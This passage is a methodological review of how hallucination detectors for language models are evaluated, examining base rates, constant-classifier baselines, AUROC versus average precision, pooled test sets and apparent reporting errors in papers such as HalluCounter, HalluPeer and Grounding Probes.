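### Clinical trials and a hidden shortcut

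Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe CHECK, a system for medical answers that pairs a database check with a classifier. The classifier is reference-free because it runs without the database. It uses several language models' next-token probabilities, on the theory that true answers give stable, sharply peaked distributions and many false ones don't.

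The training labels came from 15 clinician-written questions applied to 100 clinical trials. Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions, then checked its own answers against the database, judging separately whether each was supported and whether it was contradicted. An answer was labeled a fact if it was supported and not contradicted, and a hallucination if it was contradicted and not supported. An answer that was neither meant the database had a gap, while one that was both meant the judge had made an error or the database was inconsistent.

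The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 and an accuracy of 91% on this clinical-trial data. About 80% of the examples were factual, so labeling every example factual would give an accuracy of about 80%.

The way Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues assembled the data also makes 0.5 a misleading baseline for the AUROC. To get clear examples of both classes, they used answers the model had written from a full summary of the trial and answers it had written from the title alone. Of 1,500 answers written from the summary, 97% were factual and 0.3% were hallucinated, compared with 38% and 31% of those written from the title.

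If the test used all of these answers, about 465 of the 470 hallucinations came from title-only prompts, while 1,455 of the 2,025 factual answers came from prompts with a summary. A rule that labels every title-only answer a hallucination, regardless of content, would have an AUROC of 0.85. A classifier built on next-token probabilities could plausibly learn part of that rule, because a model assigns higher probabilities to its words when the prompt contains the facts. CHECK's AUROC of 0.95 is clearly higher, so its classifier probably learned more than this rule. A fairer test would score title-only answers separately, since a detector is most useful when the model lacks the facts.

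### Different machines for training and testing

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reduces one of the risks in these designs by using different models to label the training data and the test data. Its detector reads a worked solution to a math problem and scores every token for error.

GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each labelled the training solutions by marking passages as wrong. GPT-5 and o3, which are stronger and more expensive, labelled the test solutions, and the researchers averaged their marks.

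The separation isn't complete. The researchers combined the four training labellers by weight, and chose the weights that best reproduced the scores of the stronger labellers on a small validation set. If $s_i$ is the strong labellers' score for token $i$ and $a_{ik}$ is the score from training labeller $k$, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and minimize the average of

$$\left(s_i - \sum_{k} w_k\,a_{ik}\right)^2$$

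over the tokens. This greatly improved the labels by the test's own standard. With equal weights, the F1 of the combined labels on faulty solutions was 60, on a scale of 100. With fitted weights, it was 78. Some of that improvement must come from discounting weak labellers, but the fit will also favour any labeller that shares the strong models' mistakes. Both test labellers and two of the four training labellers are OpenAI models, as is GPT-4o mini, which wrote the solutions.

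On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained 8-billion-parameter detector had a token-level F1 of 65 on faulty solutions, up from 49 before training. It beat GPT-4.1 (47) and QwQ-32B (55), two of the models that labelled its training data, but not o4-mini (71). A detector trained on labels from several models can outperform some of them when their errors partly cancel out. In a separate comparison, training on the weighted mixture of labels worked better than training on o4-mini's labels alone.

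In mathematics, these labels can be partly checked against known answers. The researchers discarded training solutions that ended in a wrong answer if no labeller had found an error, and a test solution counted as clean only if its final answer was correct. Known answers help determine whether a solution contains a mistake, but not where it is, which is what the token-level score measures.

People rated the quality of the annotations at 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and 4.55 for code. These ratings are encouraging, but they can't be converted into false-positive or false-negative rates, and the detector's F1 still measures agreement with GPT-5 and o3. Having people mark the errors in a few hundred of the test solutions, without seeing the models' marks, would show how closely the detector agrees with human annotators.

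## Reading the scores when one class dominates

On the human-annotated MathQA questions, one of HalluCounter's BERT classifiers has an accuracy of 0.97, an F1 of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.50. An AUROC of 0.50 means the classifier is no better than chance at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. Its accuracy and F1 are high anyway because people marked 97% of those answers as hallucinated, so a program that labels every answer "hallucinated" is correct on 97% of them.

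### What a constant classifier scores

If the base rate of hallucination is *p*, a classifier that labels every example "hallucinated" has an accuracy of *p*. Because it flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is *p*. Its F1 on the hallucinated class is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

Some software also offers a class-weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct answers in proportion to the size of each class. A classifier that flags every answer gets 2*p*/(1 + *p*) on the hallucinated class, with weight *p*, and 0 on the correct class, so its weighted F1 is 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* gives the score of a classifier that never flags anything.

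| Metric | Always "hallucinated" | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | *p* | *p* |
| F1, hallucinated class | 2*p*/(1 + *p*) | 0 |
| F1, class-weighted | 2*p*²/(1 + *p*) | 2(1 − *p*)²/(2 − *p*) |

The rows for AUROC and average precision hold only if the classifier gives every answer the same score. A classifier whose scores all fall above 0.5 labels every answer "hallucinated" but may still rank the answers well.

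In HalluCounter, the judge marked about 93% of Mistral-7B's MathQA answers as hallucinated. All six versions of the BERT classifier trained on the judge's labels have an F1 of 0.90 on these answers, which is the class-weighted F1 a classifier would get by labeling every answer hallucinated. Five versions have AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The sixth, which also takes the text as input, has an AUROC of 0.76. A different threshold could make the sixth version useful, but no threshold would help the other five.

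### Reconstructing HalluCounter's chance-level rows

The five versions of BERT that Urlana and colleagues trained without the text all have an AUROC of 0.50 on the human-annotated tests, or within 0.01 of that on the general-knowledge set. The paper's other main metric is labelled only "F1-Score", but the class-weighted formulas reproduce the published figures.

| Question set | Base rate | Formula: always / never | Published F1s |
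|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0 |
| MathQSA | 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0 |
| SciQ | 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.37 |
| General knowledge | 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.55 |
| Jeopardy: arts | 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 0.17 |
| Jeopardy: geography | 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.45 |
| Jeopardy: language | 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.19 |
| Jeopardy: sciences | 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
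| Jeopardy: social sciences | 0.51 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Jeopardy: sports | 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.25 |

The differences of 0.01 come from rounding, because the published base rates have only two decimals. The match also shows that the scores are not F1 on the hallucinated class alone, on which a classifier that flags every general-knowledge answer would score 0.48 instead of 0.16.

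The paper's main Kaggle table averages F1 over the four Kaggle sets. A classifier that always answers "hallucinated" would average (0.95 + 0.93 + 0.30 + 0.16)/4, or 0.59, and one that never does would average (0 + 0 + 0.37 + 0.55)/4, or 0.23. The table's F1s for BERT without the text are exactly these, 0.59 with the contradiction scores and 0.23 with all six scores. Neither version can tell the answers apart, and the figures differ only because one always answers "hallucinated" and the other never does. They therefore don't show that the contradiction scores are more useful to BERT than all six together.

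For the classifiers that do work, giving every answer in a set the same label is also a harder baseline to beat than 0.5. Choosing the better label for each Kaggle set requires knowing only whether most of its answers are wrong, and it gives an average F1 of 0.70. The judge-trained trees with all six scores average 0.77. BERT with the text averages 0.68, below this baseline, although its average AUROC of 0.76 shows that it ranks answers fairly well.

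Choosing classifiers by F1 can select a useless one. The paper lists the best classifier's results for each question set, and its BERT entry for MathQA is a constant classifier, which gives every example the same label and has an F1 of 0.95. BERT with the text has a lower F1 on MathQA (0.88), but an AUROC of 0.82.

Several of the summary rows also appear to contain copying errors. In BERT's rows, the question–answer and answer–answer columns seem to be swapped between the detailed tables and the summaries. The Jeopardy summary for judge-trained BERT on human labels matches the science domain's figures, with the same two columns swapped, instead of the average over six domains. Correcting this would change the average AUROC for BERT with the text only from 0.82 to 0.81. In another column, for a version trained on contradictions alone with string-matching labels, the F1 for each Jeopardy domain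 equals the base rate, while the summary gives the F1 expected from a constant prediction.

### A "balanced accuracy" that is probably average precision

The paper reports a third metric, labeled "B-ACC", alongside F1 and AUROC. Urlana and colleagues call it balanced accuracy in both the draft and the published version, but the numbers aren't consistent with balanced accuracy.

Suppose a detector flags a share *t* of the hallucinated answers and passes a share *s* of the correct ones. Every flagged answer has a higher score than every passed one. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated one is flagged and the correct one passed with probability *ts*, so AUROC is at least *ts*. Balanced accuracy *b* is (*t* + *s*)/2. For a given *b* above 0.5, the product is smallest when one of the two shares is 1 and the other is 2*b* − 1. The same argument applied to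 pairs in the wrong order gives an upper limit, and together they are

$$2b-1 \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 2b$$

For the trees on TinyLlama's answers, the "B-ACC" column lists 0.93 for both Jeopardy and Kaggle. A balanced accuracy of 0.93 would require an AUROC of at least 0.86, but the published AUROCs are between 0.67 and 0.75. Averaging over domains can't explain this, because such limits also hold for averages. In one extreme case, a BERT classifier on TinyLlama's MathQA answers has a "B-ACC" of 0.99 and an AUROC of 0.47. A low balanced accuracy also limits how high AUROC can be. One set of trees has a "B-ACC" of 0.13 on Phi-3.5-mini's general-knowledge answers, which would cap AUROC at 0.26, but the published AUROC is 0.41.

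The column probably contains average precision or a similar area under the precision–recall curve, judging by the constant classifiers' scores. Their balanced accuracy should be 0.5 everywhere, but the column gives 0.97 for MathQA, 0.47 for SciQ and 0.32 for general knowledge, which are the base rates. Plain accuracy doesn't fit either, since a classifier that never flags anything would have an accuracy of only 0.03 on MathQA, where the column gives 0.97. Average precision fits because it equals the base rate for both constant classifiers.

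This inference from the published numbers assumes that the labels and the AUROCs come from the same classifier scores. Checking the evaluation code would settle the question, and the paper links to a public repository.

If the inference is right, some averages are closer to chance than they appear. On the human-annotated Kaggle questions, the trees average 0.82 against a chance level of 0.68, not 0.5. On Jeopardy, they average 0.84 against 0.55. The correction can also make a score look better. The trees have a "B-ACC" of 0.44 on Llama-3-70B's Jeopardy answers, which would be worse than chance if it were balanced accuracy. But this model makes relatively few errors, so 0.44 may be well above its base rate. The AUROC of 0.60 indicates a weak detector that is still better than chance.

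In the paper's comparison with other methods, the F1 and "B-ACC" scores on Kaggle are identical to three decimals for every method, so at least one of those columns is unreliable. LexicalSimilarity, which measures word overlap between a model's sampled answers, has a higher F1 on Kaggle (0.711) than InterrogateLLM but a far lower AUROC (0.558). HalluCounter's Kaggle entry seems to combine results from two classifiers. In the detailed results on human labels, the trees come close to its F1 and BERT with the text comes close to its AUROC, but no single classifier achieves both.

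### One detector at three base rates

HalluCounter's question sets differ in both difficulty and base rate. A hypothetical detector applied to 1,000 answers can isolate the effect of the base rate if it always flags 80% of hallucinated answers and passes 80% of correct ones.

The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the true 1s and 0s and the predicted ones. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, it is

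$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector, and by convention 0 for a constant one.

| | 5% hallucinated | 50% hallucinated | 97% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 230 | 500 | 782 |
| Flagged answers that are hallucinated (precision) | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| Passed answers that are correct | 99% | 80% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
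| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, hallucinated class | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| F1 of always flagging | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| MCC | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The detector's F1 is highest when 97% of answers are hallucinated, but flagging every answer would give a higher F1. Its precision is nearly perfect, but flagging every answer would already give 97%. This is the worst of the three cases for someone who wants to use the answers it passes, because only 11% of those are correct.

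MCC is low when either class dominates, which is a good warning that the detector's output is unreliable for one of the classes. But MCC depends on the base rate, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.25 between two domains doesn't mean the detector has become worse at separating hallucinated answers from the rest. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, but it doesn't show how many flagged or passed answers are mislabeled.

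### Pooling domains with different base rates

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate within a single domain, but it can when researchers combine several domains into one test. For example, two domains of equal size might have hallucination rates of 90% and 10%. A classifier that only recognizes the domain could give every answer in the first a score of 0.9 and every answer in the second a score of 0.1. Its AUROC within each domain is 0.5. In the combined test, a random hallucinated answer comes from the first domain and a random correct one from the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. Another 18% of pairs are ties within a domain, which count half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

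Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured this effect on a real test set. Their detector receives the source passages along with the question and the response, so it isn't reference-free. A language model that didn't write the response processes all three, and a linear classifier estimates from that model's hidden states whether the response contains unsupported claims. The test set, from RAGTruth, has 2,700 human-annotated responses, with equal numbers from six models and from three tasks: question answering, summarization and turning structured data into text.

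| Model that wrote the responses | Hallucinated | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.857 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 |

Averaging by task instead gives 0.859, so the pooled score is about 0.035 higher either way. The difference comes from hallucination rates that vary between models and between tasks. Only about 14% of the pairs that AUROC compares in the pooled test consist of two responses by the same model. A rule that scored each response only by the hallucination rate of the model that wrote it would have a pooled AUROC of 0.72, and a rule that used only the task's hallucination rate would have 0.73.

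Pooling tasks can make a weak detector look skilled even when it does no better than chance on some of them. Rathmayr and colleagues also tested MiniCheck, a model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. Its AUROC was 0.663 on the pooled test, but between 0.490 and 0.605 on the individual tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, asked directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, scored 0.661 on the pooled test but 0.421 on data-to-text, which is worse than chance.

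A pooled score can also reflect differences between groups in other features, such as response length. Length alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.664, but only 0.515 on summarization and 0.482 on data-to-text. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

The pooled AUROC is appropriate in some settings. If a company sends the most suspicious responses from all its models to one team of reviewers, the detector should rank the error-prone model's responses first, and doing so raises its pooled AUROC. For a user who has already chosen GPT-4, the relevant figure is 0.811.

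HalluCounter's Kaggle and Jeopardy scores are averages over domains, so differences between domains don't inflate them. But its human-labelled test mixes answers from several models within each domain, and such mixing appeared to raise AUROC by about 0.07 in the judge-labelled tests.

A threshold chosen on pooled data can also fail on a subgroup. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all responses, within 0.006 of the best possible at any cut-off. On responses from the two GPT models, its F1 fell to about 0.40. Flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.52 on the pooled test and about 0.18 on those two models. The probe therefore adds information in both cases, but flagging everything already achieves more than half of its pooled F1. Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone with a different base rate to choose a new threshold.

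### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews

When hallucinations are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its true detections, just as a judge's can. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested this case on reviews that scientists wrote for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the submitted paper contradicted or did not support it. Their detectors receive content from the submitted paper, so they too use a reference.

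For training, the researchers had a language model insert false claims into about half of a set of real reviews, which let them make as many examples as they wanted. For the final test, two experts checked 1,161 unaltered reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%.

Lin and colleagues published the detection and false-positive rates. The other columns follow from those rates and the 1,141 reviews without hallucinations.

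| Detector | Found, of 20 | False-positive rate | Reviews flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 22.1% | 272 | 7% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 29.5% | about 356 | 5% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 23.1% | about 280 | 6% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 34.0% | about 402 | 3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 0.3% | about 20 | 85% | 0.92 |

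The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every hallucination, but 252 of the 272 reviews it flagged were false alarms. Its accuracy was 78%, while a program that flagged nothing would have reached 98%. In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 reviews that a fine-tuned detector had flagged in a larger collection and confirmed 11 hallucinations, a similarly low precision of 5.5%.

The same type of detector scored much better on the synthetic test. Trained on altered reviews from another conference, Qwen3-32B had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.85 on altered NeurIPS reviews. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. If both error rates had stayed the same on the real reviews, the lower base rate alone would have reduced precision to about 10%. Precision fell further because the false-positive rate rose to 22%, although higher recall partly offset this.

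A precision of 7% can be acceptable for a first screen, which is how Lin and colleagues propose using the detector, with a person or a stronger model checking what it flags. On this sample, that person would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and miss no hallucinations. If the flags were used to accuse reviewers automatically, more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 would be far better for that purpose, though it missed three hallucinations. The whole difference in recall between the two systems comes from those three cases, out of only 20.

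Fine-tuning improved both Qwen models. It raised the detection rate and lowered the false-positive rate, and Lin and colleagues point out that changing the threshold can't do both at once.

F1 can also mislead when the classes are balanced, as in their synthetic test. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of any prompted model on whole reviews, at 0.68, but flagging every review would have scored about 0.67. Llama-3.3-70B had one of the lowest F1 scores, at 0.34, yet the two models' MCCs were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. GPT-5.2 flagged most reviews and Llama-3.3-70B flagged few, but both barely distinguished altered reviews from unaltered ones.

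### Choosing between AUROC and average precision

AUROC alone isn't enough when hallucinations are rare, as the two best detectors of real peer-review errors show. If each detector's yes-or-no answer is its only score, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.89 for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. But average precision is 0.73 for Claude and 0.07 for Qwen, against a chance level of 0.017.

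AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive range from 0 to 100%, so a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 22% affects it only modestly. With 1,141 correct reviews, that rise means 252 false alarms instead of 3. Average precision weights each correct detection by the detector's precision at that point in the ranking, so it more closely reflects what someone sees when reading down a list of flagged answers.

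Average precision has the opposite weakness when nearly everything is hallucinated. On HalluCounter's human-annotated MathQA questions, chance is about 0.97 and the maximum is 1. If the "B-ACC" column is average precision, the trees with all six scores get 0.98 and BERT with the text gets 0.99. Their AUROCs are 0.67 and 0.82, a clear difference that average precision nearly hides when rounded to two decimals.

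The remedy is to calculate average precision for the rarer class. On MathQA, correct answers would be the positive class, and the detector would rank answers from least to most suspicious. Chance level would then be 0.03, and the score would measure how well the detector picks out the few correct answers.

Average precision (AP) is easier to interpret when rescaled as (AP − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, so that chance scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. An AP of 0.98 with a base rate of 0.97 becomes 0.33. Adjusted scores still aren't fully comparable across domains, because a detector with the same error rates can get different adjusted scores at different base rates. The adjustment also magnifies rounding error. Because 0.98 and 0.97 are rounded, the true adjusted score could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.57.

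For comparisons between domains with different base rates, AUROC is therefore the better of the two. For deciding whether a detector is useful in one domain, average precision on the rare class gives more relevant information, provided that the test has the base rate expected in use. A test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers can't provide that directly, although researchers can recalculate precision for another base rate *p* from the detection rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*:

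$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

The formula assumes that both rates carry over to the new setting, which was not quite true for the peer reviews.

### Metrics to report together

No single score covers all these cases, but a short set does. For each domain, and for each model that wrote the answers, a results table should have:

- the number of hallucinated answers and the number of correct ones, because every other figure depends on them or becomes imprecise when one of them is small;
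- AUROC, to show whether the detector ranks answers better than chance;
- average precision for the rarer class, with its chance level beside it;
- the four counts of the confusion matrix at a threshold fixed before the test, from which readers can calculate precision, recall, balanced accuracy, MCC and either kind of F1.

The same table should include the scores of the two constant classifiers. These take no computing time and would have shown at once that BERT's scores on MathQA were identical to those of "always hallucinated". If the researchers also give an overall AUROC, they should say whether they averaged it over domains or computed it from pooled answers, and preferably give both.

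The confusion matrix and AUROC are most informative when they lead to different conclusions about a detector. If the matrix shows that the detector gave every answer the same label but AUROC is well above 0.5, the scores help separate the two classes and the threshold is in the wrong place. If AUROC is also 0.5, as it was for BERT without the text on every human-annotated set, a new threshold won't help, and the problem must be in the inputs, the trained model or the test procedure.

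## Finding out why a detector falls to chance in one domain

A detector's AUROC can fall to 0.5 in one domain for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The cause might be a program that feeds the classifier blank inputs, which more human labels won't fix, or a judge that mislabelled the whole domain, in which case a better classifier won't help.

### Five causes and their checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
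|---|---|---|
| The classifier gives every answer the same score | Look at the distribution of scores | One value, or a very narrow range |
| The labels are wrong in that domain | Change the label source, keep the classifier | AUROC recovers |
| The classifier or its input format fails | Change the classifier, keep the labels and features | The other classifier works |
| The classifier learned cues of its training dataset | Train on one domain, test on another | Good scores at home, chance elsewhere |
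| The features carry no signal there | Train and test on human labels from that domain | Still chance, with more than one kind of classifier |

Each check changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Looking at the scores takes a minute, while the last check requires annotators.

A constant output is partly a symptom of another problem, but it helps narrow down the cause. Identical scores suggest a fault in the inputs or the training, because a classifier with weak features usually gives scores that vary but are uninformative.

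Wrong labels rarely lower AUROC to 0.5. By Menon and colleagues' formula, random errors in the test labels reduce a true AUROC of 0.84 to 0.50 only if the labels carry no information about which answers are hallucinated, and someone reading fifty labelled answers would notice labels that bad.

The last check needs a split by question, with all ten answers to a question in the same half. Otherwise, the classifier can recognize questions from training and look better than it is.

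### The BERT collapse in HalluCounter

Urlana and colleagues do not explain why the BERT classifiers that receive only NLI scores have chance-level AUROCs, but their tables contain most of the checks needed to investigate this.

Label quality doesn't explain why BERT falls to chance on the human-annotated Jeopardy answers. BERT gets 0.50 whether its training labels came from the judge or from string matching, and trees trained on the judge's labels reach 0.84 on the same answers. The trees use the same scores as BERT, so the scores do carry a signal. Domain shift is also an unlikely cause, because the human-annotated questions come from the same collections as the training questions, and BERT with all six scores gets 0.85 on the judge-labelled Jeopardy test.

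That leaves the classifier or its input and, judging by the published numbers, the input is more likely. The Jeopardy tables list 60 AUROCs for these classifiers (six domains, five sets of scores and two label sources), and all are 0.50. If the scores were random, the AUROCs would vary more. With about 1,600 answers per domain, they would have a standard deviation of at least 0.014, and only about a quarter would round to 0.50. The classifiers must have given nearly every answer the same score. Each classifier also gave the same label in every domain of its dataset, whether 32% or 97% of the answers were hallucinated.

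One possible explanation is that BERT's inputs hardly varied, since a trained BERT gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The program that wrote the human test's scores into sentences for BERT may have left the numbers out or filled them in wrongly, so that BERT read practically the same sentence thousands of times. This wouldn't have affected the trees, which take the numbers directly. The general-knowledge set doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Its AUROCs range from 0.49 to 0.51, so at least a few of its inputs must have differed.

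Faulty training could still be the cause if the researchers trained new classifiers for the human test, but it would have had to fail 20 times, once for each combination of five sets of scores, two label sources and two datasets. Printing a few of the sentences that BERT received would probably settle the question.

It would also help to interpret BERT's better results. The version that also reads the text performs worse on the human-labelled Jeopardy test than on the judge-labelled one. If its sentences were also missing their input scores, its result on the human-labelled test came from the text alone, and the missing scores could account for part of the drop. Deliberately blanking the scores and retesting would show whether they contribute anything.

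### One model's science answers

The same method reveals a second suspicious result, this time on judge-labelled data. The table shows AUROCs on SciQ science questions, grouped by the model that wrote the answers. The string-matching column appears to use string-matching labels for both training and testing.

| Model that wrote the answers | Trees, six scores, judge labels | Trees, six scores, string matching | BERT, six scores, judge labels | BERT, scores and text, judge labels |
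|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

For Mistral-7B, changing the classifier or the labels doesn't help. Only the version that also takes the text as input does better than chance, so the agreement scores carry no signal for these answers.

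It would be odd if Mistral-7B itself caused this, because the scores work for five other models on the same questions, and trees reach 0.76 on Mistral-7B's own Jeopardy answers. The judge-trained trees also flagged nearly all of its science answers, although the judge marked only about 38% as hallucinated. That could happen if the program had paired the answers with the wrong questions, so that it compared answers to different questions and found disagreement everywhere. This is a guess, but recomputing the scores for a handful of questions would test it. A scrambled file can give the same results as features with no signal, so data errors should be ruled out before concluding that the features have none.

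### Why agreement says little in mathematics

The trees' weak results in mathematics are unrelated to BERT's collapse. Using all six scores, trees trained on the judge's labels get 0.67 on the human-labelled MathQA questions and 0.62 on MathQSA, while trees trained on string-matching labels get 0.66 and 0.63. The label source therefore makes no real difference. The classifier also had enough mathematical examples, since about three quarters of the Kaggle training questions are mathematical.

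MathQA's base rate of 97% doesn't lower AUROC by itself, but the scores also mean something different there. Agreement is a useful signal when right answers tend to repeat and wrong ones tend to vary. If a model can hardly do the task, some of its few right answers are lucky and appear only once in ten tries, while many of its wrong answers come from a mistake it makes every time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and 30 of the 1,000 answers are right. Twenty of the right answers come from two questions that it always gets right. The other ten come from ten questions that it gets right only once each, with nine varied wrong answers. On each of 30 further questions, it gives the same wrong answer ten times, and on each of the remaining 58, it gives ten varied wrong answers. In total, 300 wrong answers are repeated and 670 are varied.

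A detector that scores disagreement ranks the 20 steady right answers correctly against the scattered wrong ones, but ties them with the repeated wrong ones. It ties the ten lucky hits with the scattered wrong answers and puts them on the wrong side of the repeated ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$\frac{20}{30}\left(\frac{670}{970}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{300}{970}\right)+\frac{10}{30}\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{670}{970}\right)=0.68$$

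The numbers are invented, but they show how a good detector with clean labels can have an AUROC near 0.67. Without the lucky hits and the repeated mistakes, the AUROC would be 1.

Urlana and colleagues list as a limitation that HalluCounter may do poorly when all of a model's answers are hallucinated. In one of their error cases, a quiz question asked a model to complete "an oldie but", and the model answered "Goldfinger" five times, "gold" three times, and "goldmine" and "Goldfish Crackers" once each. All ten answers are wrong, but they agree well enough that HalluCounter did not flag the question and recommended "Goldfinger". The researchers examined 500 human-annotated samples from each dataset and attributed errors on 11.4% of the Kaggle samples and 8.4% of the Jeopardy samples to this category.

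If this explanation is right, the signal should get stronger as a model gets more answers right. The judge-labelled MathQSA tests fit this prediction. The trees' AUROC is 0.55 on TinyLlama's answers, nearly all of which are wrong, and 0.78 on Llama-3-70B's answers, roughly 30% of which appear to be right.

In mathematics, BERT with the text does much better than the trees, so there is a signal that the agreement scores miss. One possible reason is the 32-token limit, which cuts some answers off before they reach a result. A classifier that reads the text could learn to spot these answers, which would help on this test but not with a model that has room to finish. The human test also has at most a few hundred correct mathematics answers, so all of these AUROCs are imprecise.

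### Training on one dataset, testing on the other

Urlana and colleagues also trained HalluCounter on each dataset and tested it on both.

| Trained on | Tested on Jeopardy | Tested on Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Kaggle | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Transfer between the two datasets appears very good. Training on Kaggle instead of Jeopardy lowers the score on the quiz questions by only 0.03, and training on Jeopardy gives a better score on Kaggle than training on Kaggle itself.

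The paper doesn't state which classifier, features or test set these runs used. The two runs without a change of dataset have the same values on all three published metrics as BERT with six scores and text, trained on string-matching labels and tested on human ones. The other two runs probably used the same kind of classifier, but the AUROC of 0.80 may come from a different test set. The run with that AUROC has a "B-ACC" of 0.61, against 0.82 for the Kaggle-trained classifier. If that column is average precision, as its other values suggest, 0.61 is too low for an AUROC of 0.80 on the human-annotated Kaggle sets, where 68% of answers are hallucinated on average. Comparing the 0.80 with the 0.76 is therefore unreliable.

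The two datasets also share the same six answering models, prompt, length limit and labeling procedures. A classifier that works partly by recognizing TinyLlama's erratic answers could do so on either dataset. These runs are evidence that HalluCounter doesn't depend on one kind of question, but they don't test it on an unfamiliar model or a different style of answer.

### Hidden-state detectors that recognize the task

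Detectors that read a model's hidden states take thousands of numbers as input, which gives them many more ways to pick up accidental cues. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested several of these detectors on RAGTruth, whose three tasks all supply source material in the prompt.

The analysis began with a rule that ignores the response and predicts a hallucination only when the task is turning structured data into text. For Llama-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text responses, 52% of the question-answering ones and 46% of the summaries. On the test set, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading method that compares how much a model draws on the supplied text with how much it draws on stored knowledge, had 0.73 to 0.75. Within single tasks, one version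 of ReDeEP fell to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text.

A detector could easily learn this rule by accident. Only the data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear classifier trained on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified that task with an AUROC of 1.0.

The researchers then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes hidden states as input. The sparse-autoencoder classifier first converts hidden states into features that people can sometimes interpret. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings were tuned on RAGTruth.

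| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first column overstates the fall, because detectors can raise their score on the three pooled tasks by recognizing which task an example comes from. Logistic regression scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's question answering alone. A detector trained on that task scored only 0.51 on SQuAD, even though both involve answering questions from a short passage.

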